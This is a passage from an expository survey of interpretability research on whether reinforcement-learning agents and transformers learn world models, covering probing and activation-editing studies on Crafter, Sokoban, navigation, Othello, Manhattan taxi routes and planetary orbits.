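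This agent estimates the value of each state but not of each action, so the usual form of P-learning doesn't apply. The researchers instead edited states and checked whether the agent's value estimates fell in the expected order. For example, mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, so they took states from just before the agent collected its first diamond and made versions with and without the diamond and the pickaxe. The agent passed if its estimate was highest when both were present.

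| Test | What the agent should value most | States | Passed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Diamond and iron pickaxe together | 3,483 | 95.6% | 25% |
| Iron | Iron and stone pickaxe together | 6,567 | 87.7% | 25% |
| Plant | A ripe plant over an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.3% | 50% |

The last column assumes that the agent ranks the versions at random. In further tests, the agent usually valued nearby water most when it was both thirsty and in poor health (82 per cent of states), and the result for food was similar (83 per cent).

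### Why the agent often walked into lava

Despite these scores, the agent collected a diamond in only 35 per cent of 10,000 episodes, and 69 per cent of episodes ended when it walked into lava. The results are consistent because the diamond test used only states in which the agent was already facing a diamond with the right tool in hand. It didn't measure whether the agent could find a diamond.

The reward made ending the episode attractive. The agent earned 1 point the first time it completed each of 22 achievements, gained 0.1 for each point of health it recovered and lost 0.1 for each point it lost. Walking into lava ended the episode without a penalty. With γ = 0.99, a diamond 300 steps away is worth about 0.05 now, which is less than the 0.1 penalty for losing one point of health. Recovering that health later doesn't fully make up for the loss, because the later reward is discounted.

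The agent's estimates fit this explanation. In 72 per cent of the states just before it entered lava, the predicted value was negative, so by its own estimate ending the episode at zero was better than continuing. In 99 per cent of these states, its food, water or energy was nearly exhausted, and it would soon have begun to lose health. But 64 per cent of the episodes without a diamond also ended in lava, so the agent often ended the episode while it could still have earned a point.

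Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 points for dying. It stopped walking into lava and succeeded more often at the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a ripe plant, so the first agent's diamond rate of 35 per cent was not the best achievable. This comparison doesn't measure how far the first agent fell short on its own reward, under which ending the episode early was sometimes better. A tester has to specify the goal before judging competence, and collecting a diamond was only a small part of what the first agent learned to pursue.

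### Transition model or cues about reward?

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the agent's value function contains an implicit world model. Their diamond test does rule out one simple alternative, that the agent assigns a high value to any state with a diamond in view. The value estimate depends on the combination of diamond and pickaxe, as the rules of the game require.

However, an agent could still pass by using a slightly more complex cue. The network might have learned to raise its estimate whenever it sees a diamond and has an iron pickaxe, because a reward has usually followed. Similarly, a ripe plant directly in front of the agent signals an immediate reward. To use either cue, the agent does not need to represent where its moves lead or what each action changes, both of which a transition model must include.

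The agent also relies heavily on cues such as its inventory. When the researchers swapped the inventories of early and late states in the same episode, both states received a lower value estimate with the late inventory than with the early one in 89 per cent of episodes. The agent has no memory, so it seems to use its inventory to judge how many achievements remain. This is a sensible guide to future reward, but it means that removing a pickaxe changes both what the agent can mine and how far the game appears to have progressed.

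The agent also tends to assign a lower value to a state with stone in view when it has the wood pickaxe needed to mine the stone. That would be a mistake if the estimate measured what the agent can do. But only the first stone earns a reward, so having the pickaxe may indicate that the agent has already earned that reward. The estimates can't show whether the agent knows the effects of actions that no longer affect its reward.

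Value equivalence is also an obstacle, because Crafter is partly random and the agent has a single reward function, so even perfectly accurate value estimates could fit many different transition models. The evidence comes from one training run, and the researchers replaced diamonds and iron with stone, which the player can also mine.

A more demanding test would change the route to a diamond. If the agent has an iron pickaxe and a clear path of four steps, the diamond should add about 0.96 to the estimate. If water blocks that path and the shortest detour takes 12 steps, the diamond should add about 0.89. An agent whose estimates tracked the length of the detour on many unfamiliar layouts would need to represent something about where its moves lead, not only which objects tend to come before a reward.

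## Probing and editing the activations of reinforcement-learning agents

The outputs of an agent's network, such as its choices and value estimates, can show what information the network has, but not where it stores that information. To find out where, researchers read the network's activations with a probe, then edit them to see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

### Training and scoring a probe

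Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the courier's network represents which bank the courier is on. Using a linear probe takes four steps:

1. Run the agent for many episodes, recording its activations and the correct bank at each step.
2. Give every activation a weight for each possible answer. An answer's score is the sum of the activations multiplied by their weights, and the probe picks the answer with the highest score.
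3. Adjust the weights until the probe's answers fit the recorded ones as well as possible, without changing the agent's network.
4. Test the probe on new episodes.

Researchers usually prefer linear probes because a more flexible one could work out the answer for itself from activations that contain only the ingredients.

Accuracy is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. In the Sokoban puzzles discussed below, the agent never steps again on roughly 80 per cent of squares, so a probe that always predicted "never" would be right 80 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore often use the F1 score. An answer's F1 score is high only if the probe finds most cases of that answer and is usually right when it predicts it. The macro F1 score is the average over all possible answers. With five possible answers, the probe that always predicted "never" would have a macro F1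 of about 0.18. For quantities such as a ball's position, researchers use R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse.

Even a high score needs controls:

| Control | What the researcher probes | What a high score would show |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | The same network with random weights | The network's design preserves the fact without any learning |
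| Shuffled labels | The usual activations, paired with answers from other moments | The test has a fault, since there is nothing to find |
| Raw input | The observation itself | The fact was easy to read before the network did anything |

The probe's weights for an answer also give a direction in which to push the activations:

h′ = h + αw

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and α is the strength of the edit. If the courier uses what the probe found, adding the weights for "far bank" should make it act as though it were on the far bank. The researcher should state the expected behaviour beforehand to avoid the circular reasoning described earlier. The researcher also needs to test random directions of the same size as a control, because any large enough edit will disturb a network.

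### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game from rewards on 900,000 generated levels. "Model-free" means that its designers gave it no separate module for predicting the next state. The agent's network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the 8 × 8 grid, and it updates these activations three times before each move.

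The agent solved 97.3 per cent of unseen levels, so its average failure rate was 0.027 if all of them are solvable. Bush and colleagues also designed 25 levels with a trap and made eight versions of each by rotating and reflecting it. In these levels, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and pushing the box onto that target blocks the way to another box. The agent solved none of these 200 levels, but it solved the vast majority when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps first. Standing still is a legal move, so the agent could have paused on its own. It therefore violates any limit on failure that must hold for every level, although it evidently had the knowledge to solve most of the trap levels.

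The researchers probed for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which a box will next leave it. In both cases the answer can also be "never". The board doesn't show either fact, because both depend on what the agent does later. Averaging the reported F1 scores over the five answers gives these results for the best layer:

| Fact about a square | Probe sees | Raw board | Agent's activations |
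|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next approach | That square only | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| Agent's next approach | 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Next push of a box | That square only | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Next push of a box | 3 × 3 squares | 0.52 | 0.95 |

Letting the probes see neighbouring squares roughly doubled the scores of those trained on the raw board but made little difference to those trained on the network's activations. The network therefore seems to store each square's part of the plan at that square. The raw board is a fairly weak control, since no linear function of a few squares can solve a puzzle. However, the researchers also probed versions of the network from early in training. The better the probes did on a version, the more extra levels the agent could solve when given time to compute.

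The researchers also tested whether the agent stores a list of moves, such as "left, left, up", and found little evidence that it does. They trained probes to predict its action one to ten steps ahead. These did only slightly better on the network's activations than on the raw board, even though they had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes. The agent's plan seems to record what will happen at each square but not when it will happen.

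To test whether the agent uses the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent took the short route. They then added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. There were 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for a box's route:

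| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe direction | Agent's route, random direction | Box's route, probe direction | Box's route, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe's directions worked better than random ones in every layer, but the random directions' success rates varied widely. For the agent's route in layer 3, the standard deviation across five random directions was 37.9 points, so at least one of them must have succeeded on roughly 70 per cent of levels. The agent is evidently quite easy to divert by accident. The box edits in layer 3 are better evidence, because random directions rarely worked there.

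Leaving out the "never" part of the edit reduced success, especially for edits to the agent's own route, so much of that effect came from marking squares as out of bounds. Edits could also help the agent. On the trap levels, adding the direction for entering the corridor or for pushing the box aside let it solve levels that it otherwise failed unless given extra time. But in layer 2, the edit to the box's direction did no better than a random edit.

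The researchers found similar evidence in three other Sokoban networks, including one with no memory between steps. Two of the three needed edits four times as strong.

### How the network builds its plan

A probe can find only what the researcher thinks to look for, and it may rely on activations that are only correlated with the ones the network uses. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, therefore directly examined another Sokoban network of the same design. Each of its 96 channels is a grid with one activation per square, and the researchers identified 59 of them as path channels, which hold parts of the plan. For example, a high activation in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

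Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous step cut the agent's solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

The network's weights show how it builds the plan:

1. Some weights activate squares next to the agent, the boxes and the targets.
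2. Others extend each path by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked path and cancel it.
4. Where two paths compete for a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Steps 2 and 3 contain part of a transition model, because the weights encode where a push moves a box and where a box can't go. The network applies these steps both to the route it takes and to routes it later rejects. A record of the agent's usual behaviour wouldn't include the rejected routes.

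The researchers tested this account by changing individual parts of the network. When they made the negative activations near a wall positive, the plan ran through the wall. When they strengthened the path-extending weights by 40 per cent, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Four other networks with different random starting weights had the same kinds of path-extending weights.

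They also compared editing the channels with editing along a probe's directions, by trying to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take:

| Edited part of the plan | Success through path channels | Success through a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% | 20.7% |

Edits to the agent's movement worked less well partly because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The probe's success rate of 20.7 per cent is far below the rates Bush and colleagues report, but their edits also marked the short route as out of bounds, in levels designed to offer an alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes found "a predictive, not causal representation", because the probes gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. A weak response to a probe-based edit may therefore mean that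 the probe found the wrong direction, even if the network does use the fact the probe was trained to detect.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) turns the Sokoban findings into a checklist. It separates claims about what a probe can recover from claims about how the plan develops, such as whether the agent revises a blocked route. A high probe score supports only claims about what the probe can recover.

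The main theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't cover these agents, because Sokoban has irreversible moves and the agents pursue only one goal. They still contain at least part of a model.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) studied agents that see nothing, whereas a Sokoban agent sees the whole board. The agents had to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses, knowing only their own position and heading, the target's position and their previous action.

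In unfamiliar houses the agents reached the target in 95.1 per cent of episodes, an average failure rate of about 0.05. To measure efficiency, the researchers scored each failure as zero and each success as the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's route. The average score was 62.9 per cent. The shortest route is a harsh standard for an agent that can find walls only by bumping into them. A simple wall-following program scored 46 per cent, even though the researchers told it which way to turn at each wall.

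A linear probe of the agent's memory classified whether the agent's last move had ended in a collision with 98 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A probe using only 10 of the 3,072 activations reached 96 per cent. The agents had no collision sensor, so they had to infer collisions from how far they had moved.

The researchers tested whether the agent's memory contained a map by training a separate, non-linear network to use the agent's final memory to predict the free space near its route. The predicted maps overlapped the true maps by 32.5 per cent on average (shared area divided by combined area), compared with 12.5 per cent for an untrained network that the researchers moved along the same routes. Each predicted map was partly based on common patterns in house layouts. Where the agent had followed one wall, for example, the prediction network often added a parallel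 one, as in a corridor.

The same test gave mixed results for agents with a depth camera. The overlap was 40.1 per cent for the trained agent and 42.9 per cent for an untrained one, but the trained agent did better on a score that gives equal weight to free and blocked space, by 61.8 to 53.1 per cent. Without the untrained control, the 40.1 per cent could have been mistaken for evidence of a learned map. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that agents may learn detailed maps only when easier solutions aren't available, and an agent with a depth camera has less need to remember walls because it can detect them directly.

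The researchers also tested whether the blind agents' memories were useful. They trained a second blind agent to use the first agent's memory. After the first agent reached its target, they copied its final memory into the second agent, which began at the same starting point. The second agent scored 85.0 per cent for route efficiency, compared with 62.9 per cent for the first. This difference overstates the benefit of the memory, partly because the researchers left out episodes in which the first agent had failed. Second agents with an empty memory, or one from an untrained network, are a fairer comparison, and they scored about 13 points lower than the agent with the real memory.

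The second agent took shortcuts through places the first hadn't visited. It did equally well on the return journey, so the memory was more than a list of moves. But the transplant shows only that another agent can learn to use the memory this way, so the evidence about how the first agent used it comes from limiting how much that agent could remember. When it could use only its latest observation, it almost never reached the target. Its performance improved as it was allowed to remember more steps, up to about 1,000.

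Li and colleagues cite these maps as an apparent internal representation of the world in a model-free agent. A map of free space implies which moves will succeed, so it is closer to a transition model than a record of the agent's position would be. However, the experiments recovered the map only roughly, and only near places the agent had been.

### Agents with a known best score

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compares trained networks with the known optimal agents for 14 small tasks. In ten of the tasks, the network predicts the next result from a random source, such as a biased coin. In the other four, it repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payoffs. Each 20-step episode has new hidden probabilities. Meta-training means training across many such episodes, so that the network learns to use its memory to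 adapt within each one.

A Bayes-optimal agent performs best on average. It starts with the correct probability for each possible coin bias and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every toss. If all biases are equally likely at the start, it needs to store only the number of heads and tails so far. After h heads in n tosses, it assigns heads a probability of (h + 1) ÷ (n + 2) on the next toss, so two heads and a tail give 3/5.

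The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. To compare them internally, the researchers trained a small network to translate one agent's memory into the other's. They then made two checks:

- The translated memory should be close to the other agent's actual memory after the same history.
- If the other agent receives the translated memory, it should produce the same output as the original agent.

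The second check is a form of editing, because it replaces an agent's memory and tests what the agent does.

Translation from the trained networks to the optimal agents worked well on both checks. In the other direction, the outputs didn't always match. Mikulik and colleagues think the trained networks remember more than they need. The sequences heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–heads give the optimal agent the same counts but may leave the network in different states, and no translation can turn one set of counts into both states. The method may have added to the mismatch, because it set the rest of the network's memory to average values.

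On the slot-machine tasks, the memories of untrained networks could often be translated about as well as those of trained ones. The researchers suspect a "reservoir effect", in which a large random network with memory responds differently to almost every history, so a flexible translator can recover the counts from its memory. Successful translation therefore doesn't show that training put the information there. The output check is more informative, because an untrained network doesn't act on the information.

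The counts of wins and losses determine the best estimate of each machine's payoff probability. These networks therefore behaved nearly optimally and had something close to an internal estimate of how their world responds to each action. But each network learned only one kind of task with one goal, so the result doesn't test the theorems that require many goals.

### Networks trained to predict

Stooke and colleagues sorted the internal states of one of the 2021 XLand agents with a Kohonen network, a method that places similar patterns of activation close together on a grid. Some regions of the grid corresponded to facts about the agent's world, such as whether its goal was currently met. This is partly by design, because the agents' training included an extra loss for predicting goal-relevant facts. The analysis concerned the present state, not the effects of actions, and it didn't test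 edits to the activations.

IRIS and DIAMOND are more extreme examples. Both are learned simulators that predict the next image of a video game, so that an agent can practise inside them. Engineers call them world models, but Li and colleagues point out that such a network doesn't necessarily contain a world model in their sense. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed both networks on 10,000 images each from the Atari games Breakout and Pong. The R² scores for Breakout were:

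| Fact | Raw image | Untrained network | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle position | 0.999 | −1.14 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | −1.18 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ball's horizontal position | −1.31 | −1.21 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball's vertical position | −0.48 | −1.22 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

With shuffled labels, all four scores were about −0.5. Finding the paddle position and the score inside the networks means little, because a linear probe can read them from the image. The ball's position is more interesting, because the networks seem to have made it easier to read. The negative scores for the raw image don't mean that the image lacks the ball's position. A 64 × 64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, and each probe had only 8,000 images to learn from, so a probe that used every number could easily have fitted accidental patterns.

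Even so, these scores mostly measure perception. The part of IRIS that compresses each image already gave 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the part that predicts what happens next raised this only to 0.85. To study the dynamics, a researcher would need to probe for something a single image doesn't show, such as the ball's velocity or where it will bounce.

Zhang also pushed IRIS's activations along the probe's directions and found that larger pushes changed its predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. Almost any direction might have this effect, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. A better test would be whether an edit that should move the ball left makes IRIS predict an image with the ball further left.

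### Competence, structure and edits

| Agent or network | Competence shown, and on which goals | What researchers found inside | Did edits change behaviour as predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agents (Bush and colleagues; Taufeeque and colleagues) | 97.3% of unseen levels, but none of 200 trap levels without extra time; one goal | A plan and part of a transition model | Usually, with random directions as a control for the probe-based edits |
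| Blind navigation agents (Wijmans and colleagues) | 95.1% success in unfamiliar houses; reaching a stated point | A rough map and a record of collisions | Not tested directly; a transplanted memory helped a second agent |
| Meta-trained networks (Mikulik and colleagues) | Nearly optimal on 14 small tasks; one goal each | Counts that determine estimates of hidden probabilities | Partly; translated memories didn't always give the right output |
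| XLand agent (Stooke and colleagues) | Broad, but with unknown best scores; goals with a depth of 1 | Facts about the present state, partly by design | Not tested |
| IRIS and DIAMOND (Zhang) | Not measured | The present state | Predictions changed, but nobody checked whether they changed in the right way |

Only the blind navigation and XLand agents received a stated goal that varied between episodes, and neither could see the whole state. None of these systems had to choose between diagnostic goals. The Sokoban agents provide the best evidence of dynamics inside a network, and the meta-trained networks the best evidence of competence.

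### When an agent pursues the wrong goal

An agent can also perform well by relying on a regularity that happens to hold during training. Wijmans and colleagues trained blind agents in a single house with fixed coordinates. These agents memorised routes that were 99 per cent efficient, but they never reached the target in a new house. Tests in the original house alone would have made them look more competent than the agents that had learned to explore.

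In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills when a regularity from training breaks, but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave a well-known example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents on CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, with the coin always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents still got past the obstacles and ran to the far end, often ignoring the coin.

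This shows that the agents weren't reliably competent at collecting coins, but it doesn't show that they lacked a model of their world. An agent that predicts the results of its jumps and has the goal of reaching the far end would behave this way, but so would one that has only learned to keep moving right and jump when something is in the way. A tester could distinguish them by examining an agent's activations or by giving it different goals in the same level, though an ordinary CoinRun agent can't be given a goal.

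In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined the activations of a network trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found 11 channels that tracked the cheese's location, and editing these channels partly redirected the agent. The network therefore represented the cheese's location even though it didn't reliably pursue the cheese.

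The Sokoban network of Taufeeque and colleagues has a milder mismatch between its training and what it learned. Training penalised every step, yet the path channels don't measure route length. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route connects a box to a target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer route. An observer of its ordinary behaviour could easily have concluded that it compares route lengths.

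## World models in language models: evidence for and against

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, learn by predicting the next token in a sequence. Much of the debate about their world models concerns small transformers trained on records of one simple world, such as a board game, a street map or a planetary system. These networks receive no reward for reaching goals, so they resemble the theorems' agents less than a Sokoban agent does. More recent experiments study language models that choose actions.

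### A board inside the Othello network

In Othello, two players place discs on a 64-square board, and each new disc flips any line of opposing discs that it traps. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer that was given only lists of Othello moves and learned to continue them with a legal move. A non-linear probe could still recover the contents of the squares from the network's activations with high accuracy, though linear probes did poorly. The researchers then edited the activations to change the board that the probe recovered, and in some situations the network's predicted moves changed accordingly.

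*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. The network predicts moves for both players, and it records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not its colour. Once the researchers relabelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes worked, and adding a vector to the activations was enough to control the predicted moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiment to seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board.

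A later objection accepts that the network represents the board but holds that it does so using many local rules, each covering a few squares, instead of one general procedure for flipping discs. Some earlier findings are compatible with this view. The 2023 study found hints that the network has several separate mechanisms for predicting legal moves near the end of a game. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer network. One layer has little capacity to replay a game move by move, so parts of the board probably follow from simpler patterns in the list of moves.

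The theorems' definition of a world model doesn't depend on how many rules a network uses. If the local rules give the right board after every possible game, they encode all the transitions. If they cover only common positions, the network will get unusual ones wrong, and a probe tested on ordinary games may miss this. The Othello studies are good evidence that a network can learn to represent the present state from sequences alone. But nobody gave the Othello network goals, and its record of legal moves isn't a failure rate in the theorems' sense.

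### Why nearly perfect predictions can mislead

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies worlds with finitely many states in which each move has only one possible outcome. It proves that if a network allows exactly the legal next moves after every possible sequence, then it has recovered the whole world. This is consistent with the result that perfect performance on next-step goals reveals no transition probabilities, because the agent in that result can see the current state. The network here has to infer the state from the sequence of moves, so its predictions also show how well it does that.

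A network that predicts legal moves nearly perfectly may have almost no model of the game. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each column holds 1,000 discs, and players may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random ignores the board, but its choice is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions.

Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. Their compression test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. Their distinction test checks whether the network tells apart sequences that lead to different states.

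Two Othello networks looked about equally good on the older measures but performed very differently on both tests. The network trained on randomly generated games did well on both, and it still played almost perfectly when the researchers forced unexpected moves. The network trained on championship games did badly on both and failed as soon as it met an unexpected move.

### The taxi network and its map

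For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives a taxi's origin, its destination and a list of compass directions, but not the intersections in between. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes. A second learned from 31 million routes that were shortest on maps with altered street lengths, and a third from 91 million random walks. The two larger networks have 1.5 billion parameters each.

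All three networks almost always predicted a legal next turn. On unseen pairs of places, 97 per cent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. But the networks' compression scores were only 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50, where a perfect model would score 1.

The researchers then reconstructed a map from 6,400 rides generated by the random-walk network. Their algorithm used real streets where it could and added a false street when a ride didn't fit. The reconstructed map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and connections that would need flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct rides at the network's error rate. The map from those rides was much closer to the real one.

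In the detour test, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. The table shows the percentage of rides that were still valid:

| Training rides | No detours | 1% of moves replaced | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest routes, altered lengths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

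The shortest-route network could barely cope with detours. Its training rides averaged about 40 moves, so replacing 1 per cent of moves puts a detour in about a third of rides of that length. At that rate, its success rate fell by 30 points, which suggests that it failed on nearly every ride with a detour. The random-walk network was far more robust, although the strange published map came from it. When the researchers replaced 75 per cent of moves with the legal turn that the network ranked lowest, 51 per cent of its rides were valid.

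### Does the wrong map predict the failures?

The rearranged error formula given earlier is especially strict for street maps. Each turn leads to one intersection with certainty, so P(1 − P) is 0, and any error in the implied model means the agent fails completely on some diagnostic goal. For example, if a turn always works, an agent that bets it will work at most 20 times in 25 attempts is certain to lose.

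The failures in the detour test are real, but we can't use the formula to claim that the strange map predicted such failures on multi-step goals. The formula applies to a model recovered from an agent's answers to diagnostic goals, including either-or goals, which the taxi network can't accept. The published map also depends on how the algorithm handled rides that didn't fit. Vafa and colleagues got incoherent maps under every setting they tried, so the general result is robust, but we can't assume that each false street is a transition in the network's own model. The random-walk network had also learned to imitate wandering taxis, and the rides used to build the map were random samples from its predictions rather than its best attempts to reach the destination.

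The detour test is better evidence of incompetence because it doesn't need a map. The researchers made sure that a legal route of fewer than 100 moves always remained, so the failure rate is one minus the share of valid rides, as in the solvable mazes. Few studies of sequence models allow this calculation. The failure rate was 0.49 for the random-walk network when 75 per cent of moves were replaced by the lowest-ranked turns, and 0.92 for the shortest-route network when only 10 per cent were replaced at random.

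Even so, the test measures something slightly different from the theorems' competence premise, which concerns an agent that carries out its own choices in an unchanging world. Here the researchers overrode those choices. The goals also have a depth of 1, since the taxi only has to reach one destination.

A more direct test would give the network an origin, a destination and a single turn, then check whether it predicts the token that ends a ride. If it does, its implied map has that turn leading from the origin to the destination. Repeating this for every street, and including nearby intersections as incorrect destinations, would recover the map without a reconstruction algorithm. However, one-turn rides are unlike most of the training data, so a mistake could reflect an unfamiliar prompt instead of a wrong map.

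### A good map in an unreliable navigator

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same random-walk network. For each intersection, they calculated the average activations when a taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. The resulting patterns identified the taxi's current intersection with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

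They also tested whether the network uses these patterns. They chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. In 200 such cases, they replaced the pattern for the taxi's true position with the pattern for the other intersection. The network then chose the right move for the other intersection in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent when they used patterns from random intersections.

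The evidence about streets is more relevant to the theorems, because a street map is a transition model. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the pattern for one intersection into the network, gave it a legal move and measured which intersection's pattern grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 per cent of streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent. A separate probe found the correct next intersection for 89.2 per cent of moves from intersections it hadn't trained on. Beckmann and colleagues call the map "highly faithful", a description that fits the intersections better than the streets. Still, these results are much better than the tangled street map in the published reconstruction.

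They attribute the failures to localisation errors, in which the network sometimes misidentifies its position on its map. It stores 4,516 intersection patterns in a space of 1,600 dimensions, so the patterns overlap. Normally the true position has the strongest signal. When a ride has already lasted at least 60 moves and the destination is still at least 20 moves away, that signal weakens, and the signal for a wrong intersection can become the strongest. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of the training distribution but 5.4 per cent of the rides like those used to produce the published map. This also weakens the control used by Vafa and colleagues, because they spread their random errors evenly, while the network's own errors seem to cluster in difficult rides.

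Many mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar patterns. A taxi that mistakes one such intersection for another can still make a legal turn, and its record of recent positions often helps it recover.

To test whether the network fails because it loses track of the taxi's position, Beckmann and colleagues continually added the pattern for the correct position. The share of ordinary rides with an illegal move fell from 8.5 to 2.7 per cent, so losing track of the position explains most of the illegal moves on these rides. In a version of the detour test, success rose only from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, which means the edit prevented about a quarter of the failures. The edit may not fully correct the network's representation of the position, or something else may also cause failures.

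They also found that the compression test partly measures how hard the remaining ride is. They inspected 146 pairs of sequences in which both sequences led to the same intersection. The network correctly identified that intersection after both sequences in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they moved the destination further away without changing the opening moves, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

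The same measurements on other taxi networks don't support such a generous interpretation:

| Training | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | Correct next intersection from a probe | Success with lowest-ranked detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes, altered lengths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, smaller network | 99.7% | 81.9% | 77.5% |
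| Random walks, smaller network that also learned to predict its own next internal state | 99.9% | 94.8% | 78.5% |

Vafa and colleagues were therefore largely right about the networks that learned from shortest routes. These networks planned excellent routes in ordinary conditions despite having a poor internal map, but failed when conditions changed. We would expect this if a network is forced to learn the map only when it must perform well across a wide range of situations. However, the comparison covers only five networks, and their training differed in several ways. The two smaller networks handled detours better than the large random-walk network, so more parameters don't necessarily make a network more reliable.

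### Planets without Newton's law

A year after the taxi study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues used a different method in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They reasoned that a scientist who understands a system can learn a related fact about it from very few examples, so they fine-tuned networks on small data sets in which the right answer depended only on the state of the world. They then checked whether each network generalised in the same way from inputs that led to the same state, and differently from inputs that led to different states.

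Their main network learned from simulated orbits and accurately predicted the paths of planets, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. The researchers then trained it further on the gravitational force acting on a planet at some points of its orbit, but it predicted the force at other points poorly. When they searched for a formula that matched its predicted forces, they got a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the set of solar systems they used.

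The Othello networks tended to treat two boards alike if both allowed the same next moves, much as the taxi network grouped intersections. Beckmann and colleagues argue that such grouping can exist alongside a good map and even limit the damage from errors. But it still has a drawback, since Vafa and colleagues found that networks that did better on their test were also better at learning new tasks that depended on the state of the world.

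In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the orbit network's poor grasp of gravity to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring intervals no more similarly than distant ones. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the best linear prediction of position from the learned token embeddings had an R² of only 0.86. Gravity depends on distance, so a network that represents position imprecisely would have difficulty learning the law.

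Liu and colleagues instead gave the network continuous coordinates and added noise during training, so that small prediction errors wouldn't build up. With these changes, it learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a long curve, and they report that it developed representations of Newtonian force. So Vafa and colleagues' result doesn't show that transformers can't learn such laws. But Liu and colleagues chose these design features with the physics in mind, and a network might not usually learn the laws without that help.

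The dispute has little bearing on the structural prediction, which concerns only the probability of each next state. An ellipse and a force law give the same next position for an undisturbed planet, and the original network predicted that position well. The network also had no actions or goals. Richens and Everitt's theorem about changed environments is more relevant, because an agent that could cope with a sudden doubling of the Sun's mass would need more than an ellipse. Nobody tested the network on such a change.

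### When better action comes with worse prediction

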